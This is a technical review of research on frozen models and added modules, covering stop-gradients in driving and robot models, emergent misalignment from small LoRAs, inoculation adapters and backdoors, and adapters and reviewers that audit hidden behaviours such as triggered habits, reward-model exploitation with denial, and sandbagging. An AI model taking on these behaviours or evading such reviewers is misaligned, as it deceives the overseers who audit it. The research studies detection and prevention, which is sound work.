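Knowledge insulation combines a stop-gradient with action tokens, so its success doesn't show what the stop-gradient does alone. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, a study led from NVIDIA. They trained four versions of a self-driving model, with or without action tokens, and with the expert's gradients either reaching the base model (*coupled*) or blocked (*insulated*). All four kept training on language data, which made up about half of the batches.

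The base model had 2 billion parameters. For each scene, it wrote a short explanation of what the car should do, and the expert then produced 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. In the versions without action tokens, the researchers removed the loss for predicting those tokens and left the other loss weights unchanged. The tokens described the path that the expert had to produce, so the base model could learn about that path from the tokens, from the expert's gradients, from both or from neither.

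They repeated the experiment with three training schedules:

- Both parts train together for 300,000 steps.
- The base model trains alone for 100,000 steps, then both train for 200,000.
- The expert trains alone on a frozen base model for 100,000 steps, then both train for 200,000.

The open-loop test measures the average distance between the predicted path and the one a human driver took, without letting the model drive. Without action tokens, coupling cut this error by 26% on 1,434 ordinary scenes and by 24% on 273 unusual ones when both parts trained together. With action tokens, the difference was small, and insulation was slightly better on the ordinary scenes. The other schedules gave the same general pattern.

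This makes sense if the base model learns partly the same thing from the tokens and the gradients. When it trains on the tokens, it already learns about future paths, so blocking the gradients does little harm. Without the tokens, blocking the gradients removes the only loss that trains it directly on the future path, though it still learns something from the written explanations about how the car should respond. At least two published driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, block the gradients and don't train on action tokens, the combination that did worst here.

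### Letting the model drive

In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so each decision affects what it sees next and small errors can build up. The researchers ran every model five times on each of 827 scenes. The table shows route progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and includes only collisions where the car was at fault.

| Schedule | Action tokens? | Progress, insulated | Progress, coupled | Collisions, insulated | Collisions, coupled |
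|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Both together | No | 0.425 | 0.601 | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Base model first | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Base model first | No | 0.555 | 0.587 | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Expert first | Yes | 0.597 | 0.625 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Expert first | No | 0.538 | 0.604 | 18.2% | 13.9% |

When both parts trained together, coupling raised progress by about 17% with action tokens and about 40% without them. Coupling helped even where the open-loop test had found almost no difference, so a low error on recorded drives evidently doesn't guarantee good driving.

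The advantage was smaller under the other schedules. When the base model was first trained with action tokens, as in π0.5, coupling made no difference to progress, and the coupled model had more collisions than the insulated one (11.7% against 7.6%) over practically the same distance. The insulated model from this schedule also had the lowest share of drives ending in an at-fault collision or leaving the road of all twelve models, at 20.3%. The coupled model with the best progress had 22.6%. A developer who cares more about safety than progress could reasonably choose insulation.

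The schedules also give some evidence against the worry that random early gradients do lasting harm. If they did, coupled models should make more progress when the expert trains first. With action tokens, they made more progress when both parts started together (0.703) than when the expert trained first (0.625), and without tokens the two schedules were about equal. This evidence is not decisive, because the base model got 300,000 updates when both parts started together and only 200,000 when the expert trained first.

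Insulation didn't clearly protect language either. A separate model judged whether each written explanation matched a reference. When both parts trained together with action tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations passed, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without the tokens, the insulated model did worse, at 56.6% against 63.5%. Under the other schedules, the differences were small and neither model was consistently better. But these explanations are about driving, the task all the models were being trained on. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish whether the base model kept the broader abilities that insulation is meant to protect.

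### The same test on robot arms

The researchers then trained two robot-arm models, MolmoAct2 and their own version of π0.5, in the same four ways, with both parts starting together. The table shows average progress on three simulated tasks: stacking blocks, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a pan.

| Training | π0.5 version | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with action tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
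| Coupled, with action tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, without action tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, without action tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling did better in every pair, again by a larger margin without action tokens. Surprisingly, both coupled models did better without the tokens than with them, though in driving the tokens had helped the coupled model. If the tokens and the gradients were simply two sources of the same information, having both shouldn't hurt. Hancock and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism.

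These results seem to contradict Physical Intelligence, which found insulation at least as good as joint training with the same kind of model. The amount of robot data may partly explain this. The four π0.5 versions here were trained mostly on a 350-hour dataset. The original π0.5 was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and its published version scored 40.0% on these tasks under a similar test. With that much data, training on action tokens might adapt the base model enough to make the expert's gradients unnecessary, but nobody has tested this.

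All of the closed-loop tests were in simulation, while Physical Intelligence mostly used real robots. Each driving model took about 15,000 hours of processor time to train, so the researchers trained only one per condition and don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The differences of 0.176 and 0.103 in progress are large enough to take seriously, but the difference of 0.028 could easily be chance.

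### Why other robot models don't settle it

Some developers report that they needed to insulate the base model from the action expert's gradients. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model for robots in scientific laboratories. They argue that the flow-matching gradients make the base model's language and vision drift, so that it becomes worse at following instructions and recognising rare instruments. In their setup, training the base model directly on the expert's loss also made its activations less reliable inputs for the expert. The concern is reasonable because few training images show a centrifuge or a thermal cycler, and the base model's knowledge of them comes largely from the web.

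However, their main results can't confirm the explanation because they compare LabVLA with other groups' models, not with a version of LabVLA without insulation. LabVLA averaged 71.1% on six simulated laboratory tasks. π0, which has no insulation, came second with 63.3%, while π0.5, which has it, scored 52.4%. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't infer much about the stop-gradient's effect from LabVLA's success or π0.5's low score.

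X Square Robot, the developer of WALL-OSS, reached the opposite conclusion with its next model. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with action tokens and language data but no stop-gradient. After the early stage, the expert's loss accounted for only about 5% of the change in the base model, but the developers found that blocking this loss from changing the base model made the robot's behaviour substantially worse.

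A 5% share can matter if its direction stays the same. Suppose every step pushes a weight by 0.05 in a constant direction and by 1 in a random direction. After 1,000 steps, the constant pushes add up to 50, while the random ones typically add up to about 32. In Wall-OSS-0.5, though, the gradients from the action tokens tend to agree with those from the expert, so the other pushes aren't random. The 5% figure also applies to training after the early stage, while the argument for insulation is mostly about the early stage.

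The X Square Robot result can't be set directly against that of Driess and colleagues, because almost everything around the stop-gradient differs:

- The base models are different, and so are the robot data.
- Wall-OSS-0.5 uses learned action tokens that match visual features, in place of FAST.
- Its flow-matching loss measures the error in the final movement, which gives more weight to the noisiest inputs.
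- Its optimiser, Muon, makes updates whose size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so a new module with unusually large gradients can't overwhelm the base model as easily.

Any of these could make the expert's gradients more useful or less harmful, while better action tokens should make those gradients less necessary. Hancock and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the tokens and the gradients within each model.

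General abilities are harder to judge from the published comparisons. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0 can no longer answer questions about images. But π0 was trained only on robot data and also let the expert's gradients reach the base model, and either could have caused the loss. Wall-OSS-0.5 also lets these gradients reach the base model, but its training included a large set of image and text examples, and its developers report that it kept its general vision-language ability. So the expert's gradients don't have to destroy that ability, at least when training also includes image and text examples.

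## When the added module learns the shortcut

A freeze or a stop-gradient can keep a flawed training signal away from the base weights, but the added module still trains on that signal. If a shortcut lowers the loss, the module can learn it, and the combined model will use it even though no base weight has changed. This happens with adapters that copy too much of a photograph, and with small LoRAs that make a language model give harmful answers on subjects far from their training data. For both problems, researchers have tried supplying the shortcut through a separate module during training, then removing that module.

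### Adapters that copy too much of a photograph

An *identity adapter* reads a photograph of a person and steers a frozen image generator so that the same person appears in new pictures. The text prompt is supposed to decide everything else, such as the pose and the setting. Developers usually train these adapters by reconstruction, with a single photograph X as both the input and the target. With A for the adapter and G for the frozen generator, the loss is

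L( G(A(X)), X )

The photograph shows who the person is, but also their pose, their expression and the lighting. Reproducing any of these lowers the loss, so the adapter learns to pass them all on. If a user then supplies a smiling photograph and asks for a snarl, the model may still produce a smile.

Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, propose a remedy called *Shortcut-Rerouted Adapter Training*. Let C stand for the unwanted factors and S for an auxiliary module that supplies them to the generator. The loss becomes

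L( G(A(X), S(C)), X )

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose or train an auxiliary module that supplies the unwanted factors.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the generator, and train only the identity adapter.
3. Remove the auxiliary module before anyone uses the adapter.

A small linear example shows why this can work. Suppose each picture is a single number, t + s, where t is the person's identity, s is their smile, and the two vary independently. The adapter contributes a·t + b·s and the auxiliary module contributes c·s. The best fit is a = 1 and b = 1 − c. Without an auxiliary module, c is 0 and b is 1, so the adapter copies the whole smile. If c is 1, b is 0 and the adapter carries only identity. If the auxiliary module supplies 70% of the smile, the adapter learns the other 30%. If the auxiliary module also supplies some of the identity, the adapter learns too little of the identity.

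Goyal and colleagues tried two kinds of auxiliary module with the generator FLUX.1 [dev] and a few million photographs of people. One was a *ControlNet*, an existing type of module that makes a generator follow a map, such as a map of facial landmarks. They extracted a map of the pose and expression from each training photograph and gave it to the frozen ControlNet. The other was a LoRA that they first trained on the same photographs to learn the dataset's lighting and general look.

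| Measure | Ordinary adapter | With auxiliary LoRA | With ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-pose error (lower is better) | 16.1° | 13.3° | 12.7° |
| Match in facial expression | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.580 |
| Visual distance from the base model's picture (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.394 |
| Face-recognition match with the person | 0.715 | 0.671 | 0.712 |

The first three rows compare each result with the picture the generator makes without the adapter. With the ControlNet, the adapter interfered less with pose and expression and preserved the person's likeness almost as well as before. With the auxiliary LoRA, the adapter lost some of the likeness. That LoRA was trained on pictures of faces, so it may have learned part of what the adapter was supposed to learn, though nobody has tested this.

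These improvements are partial. The ControlNet cut the head-pose error by about a fifth, and in a version for whole-body photographs it cut the body-pose error from 167 to 138 pixels. Two other published methods, InfU and PuLID, scored higher on face recognition (0.740 and 0.774) but had head-pose errors of more than 17°. Goyal and colleagues also applied their method to only one, fairly simple type of adapter.

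### Broad misalignment from a small LoRA

In *emergent misalignment*, training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original finding, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humans. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

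Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training on the risky answers produced misaligned replies to harmless questions on other topics, both with the single rank-1 LoRA and with rank-32 LoRAs throughout the model.

For a comparison with full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, sampled about 800 answers, and had another language model judge them. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

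| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The smallest module produced the highest rate of misaligned answers. In the main comparison, which used separate runs, a rank-32 LoRA gave 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.3%. Models with higher ranks often answered in code, even when the question didn't call for any, which is why the second column matters. The pattern remains when those answers are left out. A badly chosen learning rate doesn't seem to explain the low figure for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried three learning rates and up to three passes through the data, and misaligned answers never exceeded 1.6% of the coherent prose.

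The safety advantage of full fine-tuning holds for one kind of data and one size of model, not in general. After full fine-tuning on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% after training on good advice. In smaller Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank.

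Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that broad misalignment is itself a shortcut. They averaged the model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as a "persona" direction. The rank-1 LoRA shifted the model's activations towards this direction (cosine similarity +0.17), the rank-64 LoRA shifted them less (+0.05), and full fine-tuning shifted them slightly away (−0.10). On this account, full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn specifically how to write insecure code, but a low-rank module doesn't, so it lowers the loss by strengthening a general tendency the base model already has.

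Other results support part of this account. Adding the persona direction to the activations of a model without the bad training raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions, so the direction has some causal effect. The idea about room is harder to confirm, because full fine-tuning on *secure* code also moved the model away from the persona direction, so that movement isn't specific to insecure code.

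### How a rank-1 change can have broad effects

At rank 1, LoRA's two matrices are vectors. The module uses the first vector to compute one number from the input, then adds the second vector to the layer's output in proportion to that number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the two vectors have 8,192 parameters in total. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, they could store about 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text.

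A page of text isn't enough to hold harmful advice on money, medicine and relationships, so most of the content of the misaligned answers must come from the frozen base model, which learned it in pretraining. The module only makes the model more likely to produce it. A low rank limits how complicated the change to a matrix can be, but not how many subjects the change affects. Freezing preserves all of the base model's knowledge, including the knowledge behind the bad answers.

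How easily a small module can do this depends heavily on the base model. Domingues and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRAs on 13 datasets for each of eight models, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r₀ is how often the original model shows a behaviour and r₁ is how often the trained one does, their score is

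(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5, because it is a rise of 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control LoRAs, trained on the same prompts but with good answers, scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the rise, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

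Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted the shortcut because the LoRAs could change how it combines information from different tokens in only 16 of its 64 layers. Those 16 use full attention, while the other 48 use another mechanism that the LoRAs did not modify. This is a guess, and each model had only one training run per dataset.

In the same study, LoRAs trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the standard eight questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18. Drake and Eberstadt used the same eight questions, so the 0.3% for full fine-tuning doesn't rule out changes that those questions don't detect.

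Retraining a bad module may be harder than it looks. Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned LoRAs on the safe financial answers, and the misalignment largely disappeared after about 40 examples. It did not return when they trained on the risky answers again, so the repaired model seemed resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

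### Supplying an unwanted trait

Training data for language models often mix something worth learning with something harmful. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes it after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, inoculation prompting lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

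Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a LoRA. Their method also has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach this LoRA and freeze it, then train a second LoRA on the real task data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Detach the first LoRA and deploy only the second.

The second stage runs the model with weights W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, where ΔW₁ is the change from the LoRA with the unwanted trait and ΔW₂ is the change from the task LoRA. It trains only ΔW₂, and the deployed model uses W₀ + ΔW₂.

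In one experiment, the task data were reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Riché and colleagues trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations, unrelated to sport, whose answers another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. Across six experiments, unrelated data worked about as well as data that matched the task, so a developer could reuse one inoculation adapter for many tasks.

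Nine experiments covered models from five families. The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech, a poetic style, and emergent misalignment from advice on sports, medicine and finance. The wanted traits included speaking French, adding academic references and stating how confident the model was. On average, the inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting, but the model also learned the wanted traits less well. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

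The average also depends on the choice of experiments. In three of the nine, Riché and colleagues deliberately picked traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out. In one of these, the model trained on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position, so that "le" becomes "sm". The aim was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the starting model can't write the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French. The clearest advantage of using a module is that the unwanted trait only has to be something a LoRA can learn.

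The content of the inoculation adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size gave about as much protection as no adapter, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave only partial protection.

Training against a trait, the opposite of inoculation, can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona direction, then stopped pushing. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. In the linear example, this is like setting c to −1, so the adapter has to learn b = 2 to compensate.

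### Side effects

Inoculation prompting can leave a *backdoor*, where the unwanted trait returns when a prompt has certain features. One such prompt is "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", which asks for the opposite but resembles the training instruction. Riché and colleagues tested the plain inoculation adapter in three experiments where inoculation prompting was known to create backdoors, and found none. They also ran an automated search through conversations and found no prompts that made the resulting models worse than the original model, though they call this weak evidence.

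The main drawback is the loss of wanted traits. The task LoRA is trained only with the inoculation adapter present, so part of what it learns probably stops working without that adapter. Riché and colleagues tried to reduce this loss with *gates*, small trained functions that turn the inoculation adapter down for some inputs. No version was best on every measure. One that also gates the task LoRA kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less and had visible backdoors in two of the three experiments.

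The comparison may also change as prompting improves. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace both the backdoors and the weakened traits to using the same instruction on every training example, and they propose a version of inoculation prompting that avoids this. Riché and colleagues tested inoculation adapters only with supervised training, but they cite a study in which prompting cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in the harder setting of production reinforcement learning.

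### The unwanted factor has to be known

Shortcut rerouting and inoculation adapters both require someone to identify the unwanted factor before the main training run, but they differ in how precisely they supply it. A ControlNet receives the actual pose in each photograph, so the identity adapter has little left to learn about pose. An inoculation adapter supplies a general tendency, which may not match the bad answer in a particular example. The LoRA that Goyal and colleagues trained on their whole dataset needs the least advance knowledge, since nobody has to list what is peculiar about the lighting or style, but it can't separate those peculiarities from the faces.

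Neither method helps with a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The artefacts that appeared when Eyring and colleagues trained an image generator directly on a reward are probably an example, and a module that describes a frozen model's activations could also overfit in ways its developers didn't foresee. If a developer inspects the first trained module and finds the shortcut, they can train again with an auxiliary module that supplies it. But inspection can miss the problem, as it could with the insecure-code LoRAs that scored zero on the standard questions.

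### What detaching a bad module can undo

Detaching a bad, unmerged module restores the original model, but that model is no safer than it was before. Drake and Eberstadt detected the persona direction in the base version of Qwen2.5, before its training as an assistant, so another small module could strengthen that direction again.

Detaching the bad LoRA can also weaken other modules. A useful LoRA trained while the bad one was attached may partly depend on it, just as task LoRAs lose some of their wanted traits when the inoculation adapter is removed.

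Removing the module doesn't change anything the combined model has already produced. A patient may have followed its medical advice, or a company may be running its insecure code. Its answers may also have been used to train another model, and removing the module has no effect on that model. Filtering the visibly harmful answers out of the training data might not be enough, since Domingues and colleagues list harmless and semantically unrelated data among the known causes of emergent misalignment. To repair the damage, a developer would need a record of what the model produced while the module was attached and where those outputs went.

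## Modules that report on a frozen model

Oversight is another reason to freeze a model, besides preserving its abilities, saving memory and limiting shortcuts. Developers who want to know what a model has learned, or why it gave a certain answer, can train it to produce explanations in words. But if that training changes the model's weights, it may also change the knowledge or behavior they wanted explained.

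### Why the examined model should stay the same

Suppose a company suspects that its model has learned to flatter users. It trains the model to describe its own behaviour honestly, which changes the weights. If the model then reports no flattery, the company can't tell whether the model never flattered users or the new training removed the behaviour, and the original model may still be in use.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński used a LoRA to give a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a hidden habit of answering in French whenever a prompt contained a certain code word. They then trained a second LoRA to make the model describe the habit. With the first LoRA frozen, the model described its habit in clear English in 16.6% of its answers. When training could change both LoRAs, it did so at only 7% of that rate. They attribute the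 drop to the habit itself deteriorating, though they tested only one habit.

Developers could instead keep a copy of the original model, record its activations, and train a second copy to interpret them. The activations would then come from the original model, but training would have changed the model that interprets them. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, argue for keeping the two models identical because a model may be especially good at interpreting its own activations. They cite evidence that models explain themselves better than other models can explain them. Any change to the interpreting model could weaken this advantage.

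### Describing one activation at a time

Pepper and colleagues freeze the whole language model and train only a *self-interpretation adapter*, which prepares an activation for the model to read. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and copy one activation vector h, usually from a middle layer.
2. Scale h to a standard length and pass it through the adapter f.
3. Insert f(h) into a new prompt that asks for the meaning of a word, in place of that word's embedding.
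4. Let the model write its answer, which serves as a description of h.

This is like a soft prompt with a single row that differs for each activation. During training, the loss compares the model's answer with a known description of h, and only f changes.

An earlier version of the method involved no training and only multiplied h by a number. It was unreliable because different activations need different multipliers, and a wrong multiplier still produces fluent text. For example, one direction in the model's activations is active on code that handles events such as mouse clicks. With three multipliers, the untrained method described this direction as a "small hill or mound of earth", a kind of alarm, and a formal meeting. With a trained adapter, the model described event-handling code at all three. Pepper and colleagues picked this example because it is striking, but they found dozens of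 similar cases.

Their simplest trained adapter, the scalar version, is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector. If h is (0.6, 0.8), α is 2 and b is (1, −1), the adapter outputs (2.2, 0.6). Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so this adapter has 4,097 parameters. The largest version replaces α with a full matrix W, which brings the total to about 16.8 million.

Training needs activations with known descriptions, and the researchers used two kinds. One kind comes from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break activations into many directions called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Llama Scope and Goodfire are published sets of these features, with labels written by a language model. The other kind comes from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of 49,637 Wikipedia topics. The researchers took the activation for each prompt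 and subtracted the average over all topics.

### A large adapter that transfers badly

When Pepper and colleagues trained the adapters on Llama Scope features, the scalar version reached a loss of 1.787 on held-out features. The full matrix did slightly better, at 1.743, but its loss on the training features was 0.64. With over 4,000 times as many parameters as the scalar version, it had mostly memorised the training labels. The best adapter added a rank-64 change to the scalar version and reached a held-out loss of 1.619. It had 528,000 parameters, more than the scalar version but fewer than the full matrix.

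About 85% of the best adapter's improvement over the untrained method came from b, which is the same for every activation and so can't carry information about any particular one. When h is zero, b alone makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. A low loss can therefore come partly from imitating the labels' style, so the researchers also tested the content of the descriptions.

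For topics, the measure was how often the description was closer to the right topic than to any other. For features, the model wrote new texts to fit the description, and the *hit rate* is the share of those texts that activated the feature. The table shows both results for adapters trained on Wikipedia topics.

| Adapter | Right Wikipedia topic | Llama Scope hit rate | Goodfire hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
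| Full matrix | 93.7% | 22.1% | 32.0% |
| Scalar | 79.4% | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| No training | 1.3% | 30.1% | 36.4% |

The full matrix was clearly better on topic activations, which it was trained on, but on features it did worse than no training at all. The topic activations lie mostly in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, while the features spread over nearly all of them. Training on topics therefore barely constrains what the matrix does in most directions. The scalar version avoids this problem because it treats every direction alike. It can still transfer poorly, though. A scalar adapter trained on Llama Scope features identified only 8.7% of the Wikipedia topics.

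A small adapter can also give better descriptions than the ones it was trained on. On Llama-3.3-70B, the descriptions from a scalar adapter with a low-rank addition had a hit rate of 69.7%. The training labels scored 50.0%, or 60.4% with paraphrases added to give both methods the same number of attempts. This is possible because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over tens of thousands of examples, just as a line fitted to noisy measurements can be more accurate than the measurements.

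Pepper and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRAs to read activations, and these did about as well as their self-interpretation adapters. The LoRAs identified 81.6% of topics, against 82.9% for an adapter without any tuning of the scale, and had a higher hit rate on Goodfire features (62.3% against 59.2%). A LoRA changes the calculations of the model doing the reading, but this did not clearly reduce accuracy in these tests, so the main reason to leave that model entirely unchanged is caution.

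### Finding a step the model never wrote down

The researchers then tried the method on questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model answers "Athens" when asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, without mentioning Plato. For 500 such questions that the model answered correctly, they generated ten descriptions of the activation at every layer and token. At least one description named the missing person or thing for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% for the untrained method.

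That figure overstates the method's usefulness to an auditor. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the missing link. An auditor who didn't already know to look for Plato would have to pick him out from many other suggestions.

The model may also have worked out the missing link while writing the description. An activation might represent only "author of *The Republic*", and once the adapter feeds it back in at the first layer, the frozen model can use all its layers to get from there to Plato. Linear probes are better evidence on this point because they can do very little reasoning of their own. They found the missing link for 85.6% of the questions, so the information was probably present in the activations in most cases, though this doesn't show that the model used it to reach "Athens".

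### Switching on a reviewer after the answer

Other methods examine a whole answer instead of a single activation. In *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model first answers the user with a LoRA switched off. The system then switches the LoRA on and adds an instruction to review the answer for a particular kind of misconduct. The model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail", and the system deletes the review before the conversation continues. The LoRA therefore can't influence any answer, so developers can make the reviewer as strict as they like without making the assistant less helpful.

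Such a reviewer is hard to train because nobody knows what the model was "thinking" when it answered. Dietz and colleagues got round this by giving the model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, for example by telling the model not to upset a user whose essay it was assessing. They gave a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both answers and the instructions behind each, so it could write a better-informed review than one based on a single answer. They then trained the LoRA to write these reviews. The training data covered 11 topics, including flattery, oversimplification and invented statistics.

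The main test used a *model organism*, a model that researchers give a known flaw so they can test ways of detecting it. This one is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model, for example by mentioning countries' populations for no reason. It also learned to deny doing this. Half of the test answers showed one of these biases, and the rest showed none.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
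|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed model, without the LoRA | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| LoRA, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| LoRA, trained on the flawed model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked LoRA, ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked LoRA, flawed model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

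The 96% depends on the even split between biased and clean answers. If only 1% of a model's answers were biased, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 10 biased answers and 47 clean ones out of every 1,000, so about one flag in six would be correct. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review instructions.

The comparison with ordinary Llama doesn't isolate self-knowledge either, because that model had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are stronger evidence because they often named the specific invented biases, which ordinary Llama couldn't have known about.

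In the standard version, the system runs the whole conversation through the model again with the LoRA on. The base weights stay fixed, but the LoRA changes the activations for the answer, so the reviewer doesn't use the ones that produced it. In the masked version, the LoRA acts only on the text after the answer, which preserves the original activations and saves computation. This version was less accurate, perhaps because the LoRA could no longer change the answer's activations to make signs of misconduct easier to find.

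Reviewers often worked well on topics they hadn't been trained on. The LoRA trained on the flawed model's own answers scored 96.0%, even though its training data left out the four topics closest to reward hacking. In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reviewer's accuracy was 93.9% on familiar topics and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for a linear probe. But reviewers were very bad at spotting invented statistics without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false anywhere, in which case the reviewer would have nothing to detect.

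### One reporting module for many models

A developer who audits many versions of a model may not want to train a new reviewer for each. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one LoRA to work on all fine-tuned versions of the same base model. They first made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. One introduced errors whenever a user asked it to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. If ΔWᵢ is the change that gives version i its behaviour, training runs the model with the weights

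W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_report

and changes only ΔW_report. The behaviour differs from example to example, but the reporting LoRA is always the same one, so it has to learn something that works across versions. A second stage of training then rewarded accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

One test of the reporting LoRA used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that weren't in the LoRA's training data. These models had learned not to confess. An automated investigator could question each model with the help of one auditing tool and then make ten guesses. With the reporting LoRA as its tool, the investigator guessed correctly for 59% of the models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examined a model's internals directly.

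The LoRA also helped with attacks very different from its training data. The researchers made nine models that gave harmful answers to encrypted requests but otherwise behaved normally. An automated summary of the LoRA's reports identified the loss of safety at least once for seven of the nine, but the reports never mentioned encryption. On another copy of the model organism with invented reward biases, the LoRA revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but no report mentioned the overall goal of pleasing the reward model.

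False reports are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours in the LoRA's training set, the LoRA tends to make it claim one anyway. Two models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than they could, claimed something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but other misaligned models did so in 15.8% of theirs. One such claim would therefore raise an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

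The choice of training models also changes what the LoRA reports. When the researchers added models with harmless roles to the training set, the rate of correct reports on the same misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples biased the LoRA toward reporting harmless behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues think their method mostly draws out knowledge the models already have. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a rank-1 LoRA on a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 LoRA on all layers, and a module that small can't store much about hundreds of behaviours. They don't claim that the models introspect, in the sense of having access to facts about themselves that nobody could work out from their training data.

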